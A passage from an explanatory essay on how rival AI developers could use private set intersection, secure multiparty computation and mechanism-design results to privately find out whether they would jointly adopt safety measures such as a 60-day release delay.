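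Multi-party PSI is less mature than the two-party kind, but it is fast enough for comparing lists of measures. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports laptop tests of a protocol secure against malicious parties. Four parties needed about 1.3 seconds with 4,096 items each and 5 seconds with about a million each, not counting preparations made beforehand. An older protocol took under 0.2 seconds for the shorter lists. *Practical and Malicious Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Small Sets* presents two more protocols designed for short lists and slow connections.

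The trust assumptions deserve more attention than the speed. The new protocol by Ling and colleagues gives two of the parties special roles and is secure only if those two don't collude. If A and B take these roles, C and D must trust two competitors not to pool what they know. Only one of the two receives the result, so the others must either trust it to announce the result truthfully or run the protocol again with the roles changed.

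As with the AND rule, one developer's refusal can leave the result empty, even if the other three, A, B and C, agree on ten measures. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) covers a variant that finds items appearing on at least a chosen number of lists, such as three of the four.

### "Sixty days" or "two months"

Suppose A enters "60 days of outside testing" and B enters "two months of external evaluation". The hashes of these phrases differ, so PSI finds no match. Even "60 days" and "sixty days" would not match. A's and B's phrases also differ slightly in meaning, because two months from 1 July is 62 days.

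Fuzzy PSI finds items that are similar but not identical. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) treats items as points and matches those within a set distance of each other, which is useful for locations and biometric data. *xDup* (2026) is meant to help humanitarian organizations find people registered more than once. It turns each record into a string of bits, and two records of the same person should produce nearly the same string. Freedman and colleagues suggest comparing items attribute by attribute and declaring a match if enough attributes agree.

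This is risky for safety measures. Suppose that each measure has four attributes and that three must agree:

| Attribute | A's measure | B's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 days | 60 days |
| Testers | Outside experts | Outside experts |
| Models covered | Much stronger than the last | Much stronger than the last |
| Forbidden until testing ends | Using the model to build the next one | Releasing the model to the public |

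The protocol reports a match because three attributes agree, but B could spend all 60 days using its new model to build the next one, which is what A wants to prevent. A misspelled name usually still refers to the same person, whereas changing a few words in a safety measure can defeat its purpose. Fuzzy matching also makes probing easier, because a developer can use one entry to test for every measure close to it. A language model could compare the meaning of the two texts, but the developers would then have to trust the model and the machine it runs on.

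The safer solution is for the developers to agree on a menu of measures, with each one written out in full and numbered, and then run PSI on the numbers. They have to specify who must adopt each measure, because A might accept a delay by all four developers but not one by A and B alone.

If a measure could last for different lengths of time, each length needs its own entry, and each developer should tick every length it would accept. If A ticks only 60 days and B ticks only 30, there is no match, even if A would have accepted 30. But ticking every acceptable length can reveal a developer's limits. If A ticks 30 and 60 days while B ticks 30, 60 and 90, B learns that A will not accept 90.

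Writing the menu is itself a negotiation, and it can reveal what the developers are trying to hide. If C asks for a 90-day entry, the others will suspect that C would accept 90 days. If D objects to every entry about sharing test results, they will suspect that D has something to hide, or that it is ahead. Several rules would help:

- A neutral drafter collects the suggestions and doesn't say who made them. The drafter may guess some positions but never sees the ticks.
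- Every developer submits the same number of suggestions, including some that it doesn't want.
- The drafter adds measures from published proposals.
- Nobody may strike out an entry. A developer that dislikes one can leave it unticked.

A longer menu hides the developers' interests better and makes a cap on list length more effective. But someone has to draft every entry precisely enough that four legal departments read it the same way.

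### Measures acceptable only together

Developer A might accept a delay only if everyone also shares their test results. Private set intersection (PSI) compares entries one at a time, so it cannot account for this condition. If A lists both measures and developer B lists only the delay, they match on the delay alone, which A would refuse. If A lists neither, they could miss a deal that both want.

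The simplest solution is to make the package a separate entry, "delay and shared results", which A ticks while leaving the two single entries blank. But the menu grows quickly. With *n* measures there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, counting single measures:

| Measures | Entries on the menu |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

Rosulek and Trieu's protocol compared two lists of 1,024 items in about half a second. Twenty measures can be combined into about a million packages, and four parties have compared lists of about that length in 5 seconds. No board would consider a million packages one by one, though. It would have to write a rule, such as "accept the delay only with shared results", and have software apply it to each package.

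The result can also reveal what each side wants in return. If B ticks the delay, the shared results and the package combining them, while A ticks only the package, B learns that A refuses each measure on its own. B can then guess that A will accept the delay only in return for access to B's test results, and may demand more for that access. If each party's rule for accepting measures were the secret input, the parties could calculate one acceptable package and announce only that, but this takes more than comparing lists.

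## Secure multiparty computation: thresholds, conditions and amounts

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets parties compare lists and also calculate with secret rules and numbers. They agree on a function, each enters a secret input, and they learn only the result. The function could test whether a threshold is met, find the longest delay that everyone would accept, or carry out an entire negotiation.

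The field began in 1982, when Yao asked in *Protocols for Secure Computations* how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. Developers face the same problem when they negotiate an amount. Suppose A would accept a delay of up to 60 days, and B sees no point in anything under 40. They could agree because A's maximum is above B's minimum, but neither wants to name its number first.

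Yao's solution works well for small numbers. Counting in steps of ten days up to 100, A's number is 6 and B's is 4:

1. A publishes an encryption key. Anyone can use it to scramble a number, but only A can unscramble the result.
2. B picks a large random number, scrambles it with A's key, subtracts 3 (one less than its own number) and sends A the result.
3. A unscrambles the number it received and the nine numbers that follow it. The fourth entry on the resulting list is B's random number, but A can't tell, because all ten entries look random.
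4. A replaces each entry with its remainder after division by a prime number, so that B cannot check entries by scrambling them again. A leaves the first six remainders alone, adds 1 to the last four, and sends B the list and the prime.
5. B looks only at the fourth entry. It matches the remainder of B's random number, so A would accept at least 40 days. B tells A that they have room for a deal.

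B does not learn whether A would also accept 50 days, and A does not learn whether B would settle for 30.

Yao suggested using such protocols for secret votes and for what he called "oblivious negotiation". For example, the buyer and seller of a house would each choose a complete bargaining strategy in advance. The protocol would work out how a negotiation between the two strategies would end, and reveal only the price or that there was no deal.

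### Splitting an answer into pieces

With more than two parties, a common approach is secret sharing. Each developer writes down 1 for yes or 0 for no and splits this number into four pieces that add up to it modulo 11. Three of the pieces are random, and the developer chooses the fourth to make the sum come out right. It keeps one piece and sends one to each rival. Suppose that A, B and C say yes and D says no:

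| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Piece for D | Sum | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer | 3 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 23 | 1 |
| B's answer | 8 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| C's answer | 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| D's answer | 10 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| **Column total, modulo 11** | **4** | **10** | **8** | **3** | **25** | **3** |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces the total. The four totals add up to 25, which is 3 modulo 11, so three developers said yes. B saw only one piece of A's answer, a 9, which could belong to a yes or a no. Even if B and C compared their pieces of A's answer, the sum could still come to a yes or a no, depending on the two missing pieces.

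But announcing the count would tell D that all three of its rivals are willing, so the developers should leave the total in pieces and continue calculating with it. This requires multiplication.

### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

If *a* and *b* are A's and B's answers, their product *ab* is 1 only if both said yes. The developers can't simply multiply the pieces they hold, because the full product includes terms such as 3 × 2, where A holds the 3 and B holds the 2, and neither may show its piece to the other.

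They can solve this by preparing some random numbers beforehand. Suppose they hold pieces of two random numbers, *r* = 4 and *s* = 7, and of their product *t*, which is 28, or 6 modulo 11. Nobody knows any of the three numbers. The developers then:

1. Subtract their pieces of *r* from their pieces of *a*, and announce the results. These add up to 1 − 4, which is 8 modulo 11.
2. Do the same with *b* and *s*, which gives 1 − 7, or 5 modulo 11.
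3. Calculate *t* + 8*s* + 5*r* + 40 from their pieces of *r*, *s* and *t*. One of them adds the 40.

This works because *a* is *r* + 8 and *b* is *s* + 5, and multiplying these gives that sum. Here it comes to 6 + 56 + 20 + 40 = 122, which is 1 modulo 11, so both said yes. The 8 and the 5 reveal nothing about *a* or *b*, because *r* and *s* could have been anything. The product stays in pieces, which can be used in the next step.

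Every multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers and requires another exchange of messages. Additions are practically free.

### Building the threshold rule

Let *c* and *d* be the answers of C and D. The following expression equals 1 if at least three of the four said yes, and 0 otherwise:

*ab*(*c* + *d*) + *cd*(*a* + *b*) − 3*abcd*

If exactly three said yes, one of the three-way products is 1 and everything else is 0. If all four did, the first two terms add up to 4 and the last subtracts 3, leaving 1. The test takes five multiplications.

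For the full threshold rule, each developer enters three answers: whether it would join a group of two, three and four. The developers run one test for each size and select the largest size that passes, without revealing any intermediate results.

They can also control who learns the names. Each developer has a hidden number that is 1 if it belongs to the final group and 0 if not. To tell A about C, the developers multiply A's number by C's and send A all the pieces of the product. A sees a 1 only if both belong to the group. If D refused, its number is 0, so every product it receives is 0 and it learns nothing about the others.

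If A will delay only alongside D, it can enter a yes or no for each of the seven groups it could form with its rivals. A group works if all its members said yes to it. Checking all eleven possible groups takes 17 multiplications.

Amounts require comparisons, because the longest delay that all four would accept is the smallest of their maximums. The pieces of two numbers don't show which number is larger, but Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe a way to find out in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*. The parties disguise the difference between the two numbers with a large random number, reveal the disguised difference, and then, still working in pieces, compute a bit that shows which is larger. For numbers up to about four billion, this takes fewer than ten rounds of messages.

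As with lengths on a menu, the result can reveal a participant's limit. If only A and B take part, the one with the higher maximum learns the other's exact maximum.

### When somebody cheats

These calculations assume semi-honest developers, who follow the protocol. A malicious D could falsify the count in the table by announcing a total of 4 instead of 3. The sum would become 26, or 4 modulo 11, and A, B and C would believe that all four had agreed.

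Protocols designed for malicious parties attach a tag to each piece, calculated with a key that the piece's holder doesn't have. If the holder changes the piece, the tag no longer matches. This protection adds work, and many designs leave it out. Yao's general two-party method, presented in 1986, assumes that both parties are semi-honest. Cryptographers used it for almost two decades before Lindell and Pinkas (2004) published what they believed was the first full proof of its security, in *A Proof of Yao's Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*.

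Much more is possible with an honest majority, where more than half of the parties follow the protocol. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* shows that the parties can then privately compute any function, even if all the remaining parties are malicious, provided everyone can broadcast messages to the whole group. Four developers could therefore tolerate one cheater.

In the table, a developer that walks away takes a piece of every answer with it, so the others cannot finish. A different way of splitting the answers avoids this and shows why a majority helps. Suppose A hides its answer, 1, as the starting point of a line with a randomly chosen slope, here 3. The next four points are 4, 7, 10 and 13 (which is 2 modulo 11), and each developer gets one. One point reveals nothing, but any two determine the line and therefore the answer, so the other three can carry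 on if D leaves.

The drawback is that any two developers who collude can read everyone's answers, whereas with the pieces in the table even three could not do so before seeing the result. Four rivals who suspect one another of forming alliances would have to decide whether they fear collusion more than a developer dropping out.

The developers could also send their pieces to independent organizations that run the calculation for them. A majority of those organizations, rather than of the developers, would then need to be honest.

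### Learning the result and leaving

D has a subtler option than announcing a false total. It can wait until A, B and C have announced 4, 10 and 8, add its own 3 in private, and disconnect, so that only D learns the count.

A protocol is fair if either everyone gets the result or nobody does. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that fairness is impossible in general once half of the parties may cheat. He considered two parties that flip a coin by exchanging messages. At some point one party knows more than the other about the result, and it can quit if it dislikes what it sees. If honest parties always agree on the outcome after *r* rounds, a cheater can shift the odds by at least 1/(8*r* + 2), which is about 0.6 percentage points for 20 rounds. Adding rounds makes this guaranteed advantage smaller but never removes it.

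*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can still compute some interesting functions fairly, including AND, although cryptographers had concluded otherwise for about twenty years. A and B first use an ordinary protocol to split the result into tagged pieces, then exchange the pieces in two rounds. A developer that said yes can read the result, B in round one and A in round two, while a developer that said no already knows that there is no match.

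Suppose B learns in round one that A is willing, and quits. A then assumes that B entered yes and concludes that they have a match. A is right, because B could read the result in round one only if it had entered yes. If A quits before B has received its piece in round one, B assumes that A entered no, and A loses the chance to read the result. If B entered no, it could also quit after round one and make A believe that they have a match. But B would learn nothing about A, and it could have misled A in the same way by falsely entering yes.

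The same method solves the millionaires' problem fairly, though the number of rounds grows with the number of possible values, which is manageable for delays in steps of ten days. The method cannot fairly compute whether two answers differ (a function called XOR). If it could, A and B could each enter a random bit and the result would be a fair coin flip, which Cleve had ruled out.

Two labs can therefore check whether they would both accept a proposal, or whether one's maximum is above the other's minimum, without worrying that one of them will learn the answer and prevent the other from learning it.

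Four developers can still safely ask whether they all accept. *Complete Fairness in Multi-party Computation without an Honest Majority* (Gordon and Katz, 2009) gives a fair protocol for OR that works for any number of parties, however many of them cheat. "Did anyone refuse?" is an OR, and the answer is no exactly when all four accept. The protocol is fair to A even if B, C and D work together.

Thresholds are harder. Dachman-Soled's *Revisiting Fairness in MPC* examines yes-or-no functions that depend only on how many parties said yes. Such a function can be computed fairly with up to half of the parties cheating if its two-party version, in which each side represents half of the group, can be computed fairly. "At least three of four" qualifies because the two sides would be comparing counts, which is roughly the millionaires' problem. With more than half cheating, the paper's result covers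 majority votes among eight or more parties, so it doesn't help A to D.

All of these protocols produce a single yes or no. For outputs such as named groups, lengths of delay or packages of measures, the developers should plan on needing an honest majority, either among themselves or among outside servers. Without one, they have to accept that a participant could learn the result and quit before the others receive it, although the others would know who quit.

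### Sugar beets, salaries and shares

The first large practical use of MPC took place in Denmark on 14 January 2008. Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beets under contract to Danisco, the country's only sugar beet processor. After the EU cut its subsidies, many farmers needed to trade these contracts. Bids in an ordinary auction would have shown how productive each farm was, and Danisco could have used that when it next negotiated prices. But Danisco would not accept an auction run without its involvement, because some of the contracts secured money that farmers owed it.

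Bogetoft and colleagues replaced a human auctioneer with three ordinary laptops run by Danisco, the growers' association and the research project. Each of the 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and their software split the numbers into pieces for the three laptops. The laptops processed about nine million input numbers and found the price at which supply met demand with about twelve secure comparisons. The bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights.

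The farmers had to trust that no two of the three organizations would pool their pieces. The designers also assumed that all three would follow the protocol, and they left out protection against malicious bidders because they thought the risk was too small to justify it. The organizations wanted to "choose not to know" the bids, so that nobody could be blamed for a leak. This also spared them a long argument about who should have access to what. In a survey, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

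Researchers have also used MPC for the Boston pay study and for a platform at MIT called SCRAM, which pools data on companies' losses from cyberattacks. Both produce statistics about a group rather than finding a match.

J.P. Morgan's Prime Match is the closest commercial parallel to what A to D need. An investment fund selling a large block of shares wants to find a buyer privately, because the price may fall if the market hears about the sale first. The bank used to send its clients a list of shares it wanted to trade. The list contained traces of other clients' past trades, and some clients asked the bank to remove theirs.

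*Prime Match* (Polychroniadou, Asharov et al., 2023) describes the replacement, which went live in September 2021. Each client enters a stock, a direction (buy or sell) and a quantity, all encrypted. If one client wants to buy 100 shares and another wants to sell 200 of the same stock, the system matches them for 100, the smaller quantity. If they don't match, neither learns anything about the other's order. The system processes roughly ten stocks per second for around ten clients a day, and compares every pair of clients separately. It runs in a web browser because clients did not want to install software for a service they hadn't tried.

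Prime Match protects against malicious clients, but when there are several clients, it assumes the bank is semi-honest. All messages pass through the bank, so a malicious bank could deceive everyone. Polychroniadou and colleagues argue that this assumption is acceptable because the bank is highly regulated and would not risk its reputation. AI developers would need an intermediary with equally strong reasons not to cheat.

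A fund's wish to sell is much like A's willingness to delay, since either can hurt its owner if the other side learns of it without revealing its own position. But shares are easier to match than safety measures. Two orders for the same stock refer to the same thing, and the bank can carry out the trade as soon as it finds a match, whereas A would have to carry out a 60-day delay itself.

### Proposals closer to AI

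Straumli AI, a company that designs tools to help AI developers, auditors and regulators coordinate, has outlined a "Responsible Pioneer Protocol". Labs would use a solution to the millionaires' problem to learn whether any competitor is more than, for example, 10% ahead on some measure of progress, without disclosing their own results. Straumli hopes that a lab will find it easier to be cautious if it knows that nobody is far ahead. The calculation is easy. For a lab A with three rivals, the protocol checks whether ten times each rival's score is more than eleven times A's, then combines the three answers with an OR so that A doesn't learn which rival is ahead.

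With repeated runs, A could work out the leading rival's score by entering false scores and watching when the answer changes. If scores run from 0 to 1,000, A could find that score almost exactly in about ten runs by halving the range each time. The labs would need to limit the number of runs or have an auditor rerun the tests and sign the scores. Bluemke and colleagues describe tools that can prove a single fact about an input, such as that it came from a trusted source, without revealing the rest.

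A more ambitious approach is to run the whole negotiation under MPC, much as Yao imagined with the house. Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi did this in a 2025 paper in IEICE's conference proceedings, *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems*. The parties choose from a list of items with known costs, within a fixed budget, and each party secretly enters how much it values each item. For A to D, the items could be safety measures and the budget could be the number of days they can accept losing.

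The program starts with a random package that fits the budget. It then repeatedly adds or removes one item at random and keeps the change if it raises the total value to all parties. One version also keeps some changes that lower the total, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre package. After at most 100 rounds, the program reveals the final package and its total value, but none of the other packages it tried. Earlier work by Fujita, Ito and Klein kept the individual values secret but showed every intermediate package, from which an observer could guess what each side wanted.

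Hiding the intermediate steps makes the computation much slower. With 17 parties, the version that sometimes accepts worse packages took just under three hours (10,659 seconds) and exchanged about 2.3 terabytes of data, while the less private method took about 11 minutes. With four parties, the main steps took about 140 seconds. These tests ran on a single laptop, so the times exclude network delays, which matter because MPC requires exchanging many messages. Still, four companies discussing a 60-day delay can wait overnight for a result. A more serious limitation is that separate mediators hold the pieces, and two of them could collude to recover all the secret values.

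The program also has the wrong objective for A to D, because it maximizes their total value even if one of them loses. Suppose one package is worth 4 each to B, C and D, and −5 to A, while another is worth 1 to each of the four. The totals are 7 and 4, so the program selects the first package, which A would refuse. The developers would have to add a test that each of them gets at least its minimum. Even then, D could enter 400 instead of 4 for its favorite measure and outweigh everyone else.

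### The function and the inputs

Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle for a handful of developers. It is probably harder to agree on the function.

Suppose the four developers could form either a group of three that waits 90 days or a group of four that waits 30. Someone has to decide in advance which is better. The function also needs rules for choosing between overlapping groups that cannot be merged, for who receives the result, and for what happens if someone disconnects. A developer that expects to be left out will argue for a different rule from one that expects to be in every group, so negotiating these rules can reveal positions, just as writing a menu can.

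Trusting the inputs is harder still. A party can enter a false number in MPC just as it can enter a false list in PSI, and Yao observed that a protocol can at best make this the only way to cheat. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) gives the example of a senator who wants to know whether a bill will pass. Senators can't enter a false vote when the bill is voted on, because whatever they enter is their vote, but some may lie if a colleague asks beforehand how they intend to vote. D's "yes, if the others do" could also be a lie, unless entering it commits D to something.

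## Reasons to give a false answer, and ways to make answers binding

Suppose D does not intend to delay its new model but wants to know whether A, B and C are ready to delay theirs. Under the AND rule, D can find out only by probing, which means entering a false yes, and cryptography hides a false yes as well as it hides an honest one.

### Which questions get honest answers

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, asked which functions rivals will compute honestly. In their model, each party sends an input to a trusted center, which announces the result. Each party mainly wants to know the right answer but would also prefer that the others got it wrong. Their example is biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each wants the whole sequence to publish it, and would like to be the only author.

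For yes-or-no inputs, honesty breaks down in two situations:

- **One party's input can settle the result.** In AND, a party that holds a no already knows the true result, so it loses nothing by entering yes. If everyone else says yes, they wrongly believe they have a match. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such functions "dominated".
- **Changing one party's input always flips the result.** Suppose the question is whether an even number of parties said yes. A party can lie, reverse the announced result in its head, and be the only one that knows the truth. These functions are "reversible".

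The rule "at least three of the four" has neither problem. If D holds a no but enters yes, an announced yes could mean that either two or all three of its rivals said yes. The true result is yes only if all three did, so D can't tell what the true result is. Shoham and Tennenholtz say that such rules work for any threshold above one and below the full group. Finding the longest delay that all four would accept does not work, because a developer whose maximum is zero days already knows the result.

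But D may be more curious about its rivals than about the result. McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, add the motives of learning the others' inputs and hiding one's own. Parties that care most about learning the others' inputs will be honest only if entering yes and entering no would teach them equally much on average. Under "at least three of the four", entering no can teach more, because a developer that enters no and hears yes knows that all three rivals said yes, while one that enters yes can never be sure of any single rival's answer. Even a willing developer might therefore enter a false no. McGrew and colleagues also show that parties that care most about keeping the result from one another will not compute any function honestly.

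Brânzei and colleagues measure a party's success by how much it learns minus the most that any rival learns. By this measure, an unwilling developer should not take part in an AND, because if it honestly answered no, only its willing rivals would learn anything. But if it stays away, the others will probably take that as a refusal.

### Getting rivals to send the last piece

With no trusted center, the developers also need a reason to finish the protocol. Suppose three developers each hold one piece of the result, and each would like to be the only one to learn it. In the last round, sending a piece can only help the others, so nobody sends one. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to send anything in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a known maximum length works for such parties, which rules out all the standard protocols.

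Their solution hides which round matters:

1. Each developer secretly draws a 1 with a probability of, say, 25%, and otherwise a 0.
2. They work out together whether the number of 1s is odd, without showing their draws.
3. If it is odd, each developer that drew a 1 sends its piece to the others.
4. If all three drew a 1, everyone now has the result. If only one did, nobody has learned anything, and they start again with fresh pieces. They also start again if the number was even.

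A developer that is supposed to send its piece doesn't know whether the other two are about to send theirs. If it holds back, it has a 10% chance of being the only one to get the result. The other 90% of the time, its rivals notice and stop for good. The protocol takes 320 rounds on average, or about half a minute if each round takes a tenth of a second. Lowering that 10% chance would make cheating less attractive but the protocol slower, so the developers need a rough idea of how much each would gain from being the only one to know.

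Larger groups can do the same by dividing into three teams. The original method does not work for two parties, though later researchers designed protocols that do. Halpern and Teague's result covers only functions that pass Shoham and Tennenholtz's test, so it doesn't help with AND, where a party decides on its false answer before the protocol starts.

### What probing costs

D has less reason to enter a false yes if a match would oblige it to delay. Let *g* be the value to D of the information it would gain, *L* what D would lose by delaying, and *q* the chance that all the others say yes. D gains *g* from a false yes and loses *qL* on average, so it will enter one if *g* is greater than *qL*.

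Suppose *g* is 2 and *L* is 10. If *q* is 0.3, the expected loss from probing is 3, so D does better by honestly saying no. If *q* is 0.1, the expected loss is only 1, so D does better by probing. The break-even point is 0.2. If each of D's three rivals is willing with probability 0.7, independently of the others, *q* is about 0.34 and D is honest. If each is willing with probability 0.5, *q* is about 0.13 and D probes. Binding answers therefore deter probing least when a match is unlikely, as is probably the case when rivals first approach one another.

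The value of the information also depends on whether answers are binding. If they are, D can learn that all its rivals are willing only by getting a match, and then it must wait too, so it cannot use the news to overtake them. It can still exploit news of a refusal. D learns less about each rival from "no match" in a larger group, so *g* should be smaller there, which partly makes up for the lower *q*.

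If answers are not binding, *L* is zero and D probes whenever it is curious. The possibility of probing also makes a match less informative to honest developers. In the assurance game, A holds back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose A starts at 50% and thinks an unwilling B would enter a false yes half the time. In 100 such situations, B says yes in 75 and is willing in 50 of those. After a match, A's estimate is therefore exactly two thirds, so A still does not hold back.

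Brânzei and colleagues note that parties may enter true information if others can check it later and punish liars. Others can catch and punish a false yes only after a match, when D fails to delay. After "no match", nobody ever finds out whether D meant its yes.

### Deposits, fees and signatures

Each developer could leave a deposit with a neutral holder. A developer that answers yes, gets a match and then doesn't delay would lose its deposit.

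If delaying costs D 10 and the deposit is only 6, D will give up the deposit and go ahead. A match then costs it 6, so it probes whenever *q* is below one third. With a deposit of 11, waiting is cheaper, and the break-even value of *q* returns to 0.2. A deposit of 50 deters probing no better than one of 11, because D can always wait out the 60 days and get its money back. At *q* = 0.1, no deposit is large enough to stop D from probing, though a deposit can still make D wait after a match.

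D has to pay something even when there is no match. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that small payments can fix any dominated function that isn't also reversible. For AND, the center would pay every party that says no, whatever the result, or charge every party that says yes, which has the same effect. A tiny payment is enough in their model because parties care about misleading the others only when the outcomes are otherwise equally good. But D profits from the information, so the charge must exceed *g* − *qL*, which is 1 when *q* is 0.1. A willing developer has more reason to pay, since it gets the same information and may also get an agreement it wants.

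However, nobody knows the dollar value of *g* for a frontier lab, and it could be very large. Anyone who sees the payments can tell who said yes, so the developers would have to hide the payments as carefully as the answers.

To make the match itself an agreement, they could use signatures:

1. Each willing board signs the same text: "We will hold our new model back for 60 days if the other three have signed this."
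2. Each developer enters its signature into a secure computation. An unwilling developer enters a random number.
3. The program checks the four entries. If all are valid signatures, it releases them to everyone. Otherwise it announces "no match" and reveals none of them.

To probe, D would now need a real signature from people authorized to commit the company. If D somehow obtains the others' signatures and disconnects, the condition in the text means they owe D nothing until D has signed, although D would know that they were willing. The drawback is that directors and lawyers at each company must take part before anyone knows whether there is a match, and any of them could leak their company's position.

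An ordinary cryptographic commitment is not enough here. As *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes it, the sender first fixes a bit without giving the receiver any information about it, and later reveals it in a way that proves it hasn't changed. If all four developers revealed their bits after a failed match, everyone would see who had said what. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a more useful tool, which lets a party commit irrevocably to secret information and then prove statements about it. D could use this to prove that it gave the same answer in a second run as in the first, without revealing the answer.

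### Bargaining over the length of a delay

Negotiating over an amount gives developers a different reason to lie, even if they sincerely want a deal. Suppose again that A would accept a delay of at most 60 days and B wants at least 40. They agree that each will secretly enter a number and that, if A's is at least as high as B's, the delay will be halfway between the two. If both are honest, the delay is 50 days. But A can shorten it by entering less than 60, and B can lengthen it by entering more than 40.

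Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out in 1983 how far a buyer and a seller would go under this rule. A is like a buyer who wants a low price, and B is like a seller who wants a high one. Suppose the limits run from 0 to 100 days and each side thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. In one equilibrium:

- A enters two thirds of its maximum plus 8.3 days.
- B enters two thirds of its minimum plus 25 days.

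A therefore enters 48.3 and B enters 51.7. They get no deal, although any delay from 40 to 60 days would suit them both.

A has no reason to enter more than 48.3, given what it expects from B. By the formula, B's number is equally likely to be anywhere from 25 to 91.7. If A entered 49.3 instead, it would gain the deals in which B's number is between 48.3 and 49.3, each worth about 11.7 days to A. But it would also wait half a day longer in every deal it was already getting, where B's number is between 25 and 48.3. That range is 23.3 wide, and half of 23.3 is about 11.7, so the extra waiting cancels the gain.

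The two sides reach a deal only if A's maximum exceeds B's minimum by at least 1/4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of this is ½ × (¾)², or 9/32, although a deal would benefit both sides in half of all cases.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under any rule, some worthwhile deals will fail if taking part is voluntary and nobody outside adds money. To give A no reason to lie about its maximum, the rule would have to keep A's number from affecting how long A waits. A would then wait B's minimum of 40 days, and B would likewise get A's maximum of 60 days, but one delay can't last both 40 and 60 days. In a sale, the buyer could pay $40 and the seller receive $60 only if someone else supplied the missing $20.

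For the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no voluntary rule without a subsidy captures more of the possible gains than the halfway rule does. A much simpler rule comes fairly close. The developers could fix the length at 50 days in advance and ask each side only for a yes or no:

| Rule | Cases with a deal | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits known | 50% | 100% |
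| Halfway between two secret numbers | 28% | 84% |
| Fixed at 50 days | 25% | 75% |

The halfway rule misses many deals, but mostly ones worth little to either side. Under the fixed rule, A and B in the example both say yes. Neither gains by exaggerating, because their answers cannot change the length. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. This is a good reason to ask developers about a fixed 60 days, if 60 is a sensible number.

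The theorem's assumptions fit safety measures unevenly. Taking part is voluntary for now and nobody subsidizes a delay, though a government could change both. Other assumptions fit less well:

- **The two limits are independent.** The developers' limits probably move together, as their yes-or-no answers do. This may help. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that when yes-or-no inputs are correlated, small payments can make parties honest about any function.
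- **Each side knows what a deal is worth to it.** If B has seen alarming test results, A might want a longer delay too, but A doesn't know that.
- **Every unit costs the same.** The last ten days of a delay could cost A far more than the first ten. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the usual assumption that a party's benefit rises in a straight line with money. They find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.
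- **There is only one thing to trade.** Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, studies trade in several assets. When each side owns a different one, the problem eases only if the assets are worth more together. A delay and shared test results may be such a pair.

The figure of 9/32 is therefore only an illustration, but A will be tempted to understate its maximum under any rule that lets the number it reports affect the length.

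### Evidence that only a matching partner can see

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the parties can say anything about their limits. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies parties that can prove their private information and choose who sees it.

In one example, two countries are on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong Country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover its weak point. Country 1 knows that the weak point is in one of two places, but it won't launch a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. An inspection would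 show it where to attack, so Country 2 refuses, and the countries fight a war that proof of Country 2's strength could have prevented.

A developer could be in a similar position if its best argument for a long delay is a test result that also reveals how its model works. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each party act through a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other party's device. A's program shows its evidence to B's only if B's program will do the same and keep to the agreed terms. Otherwise, A's program reveals nothing and punishes B. They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. These outcomes include the efficient deals that Myerson and Satterthwaite rule out, which become possible here because a party can withhold its information but cannot falsify it.

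The simplest programs of this kind cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves, so A and B could fail to cooperate because their programmers had written the same rule differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton's version tolerates such differences. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that the systems of the time lacked these abilities. The method also works only for facts that can be proved. A could prove how strong its model is, but it would be much harder to prove the longest delay its board would accept.

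### Conditional offers in the laboratory

Experiments on conditional contributions show how people behave when software carries out their offers. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, put 195 participants into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, participants could each keep 10 points or put them into a joint project. Each contribution gave every group member 6 points, so members earned 30 points each if everyone contributed and 10 each if nobody did.

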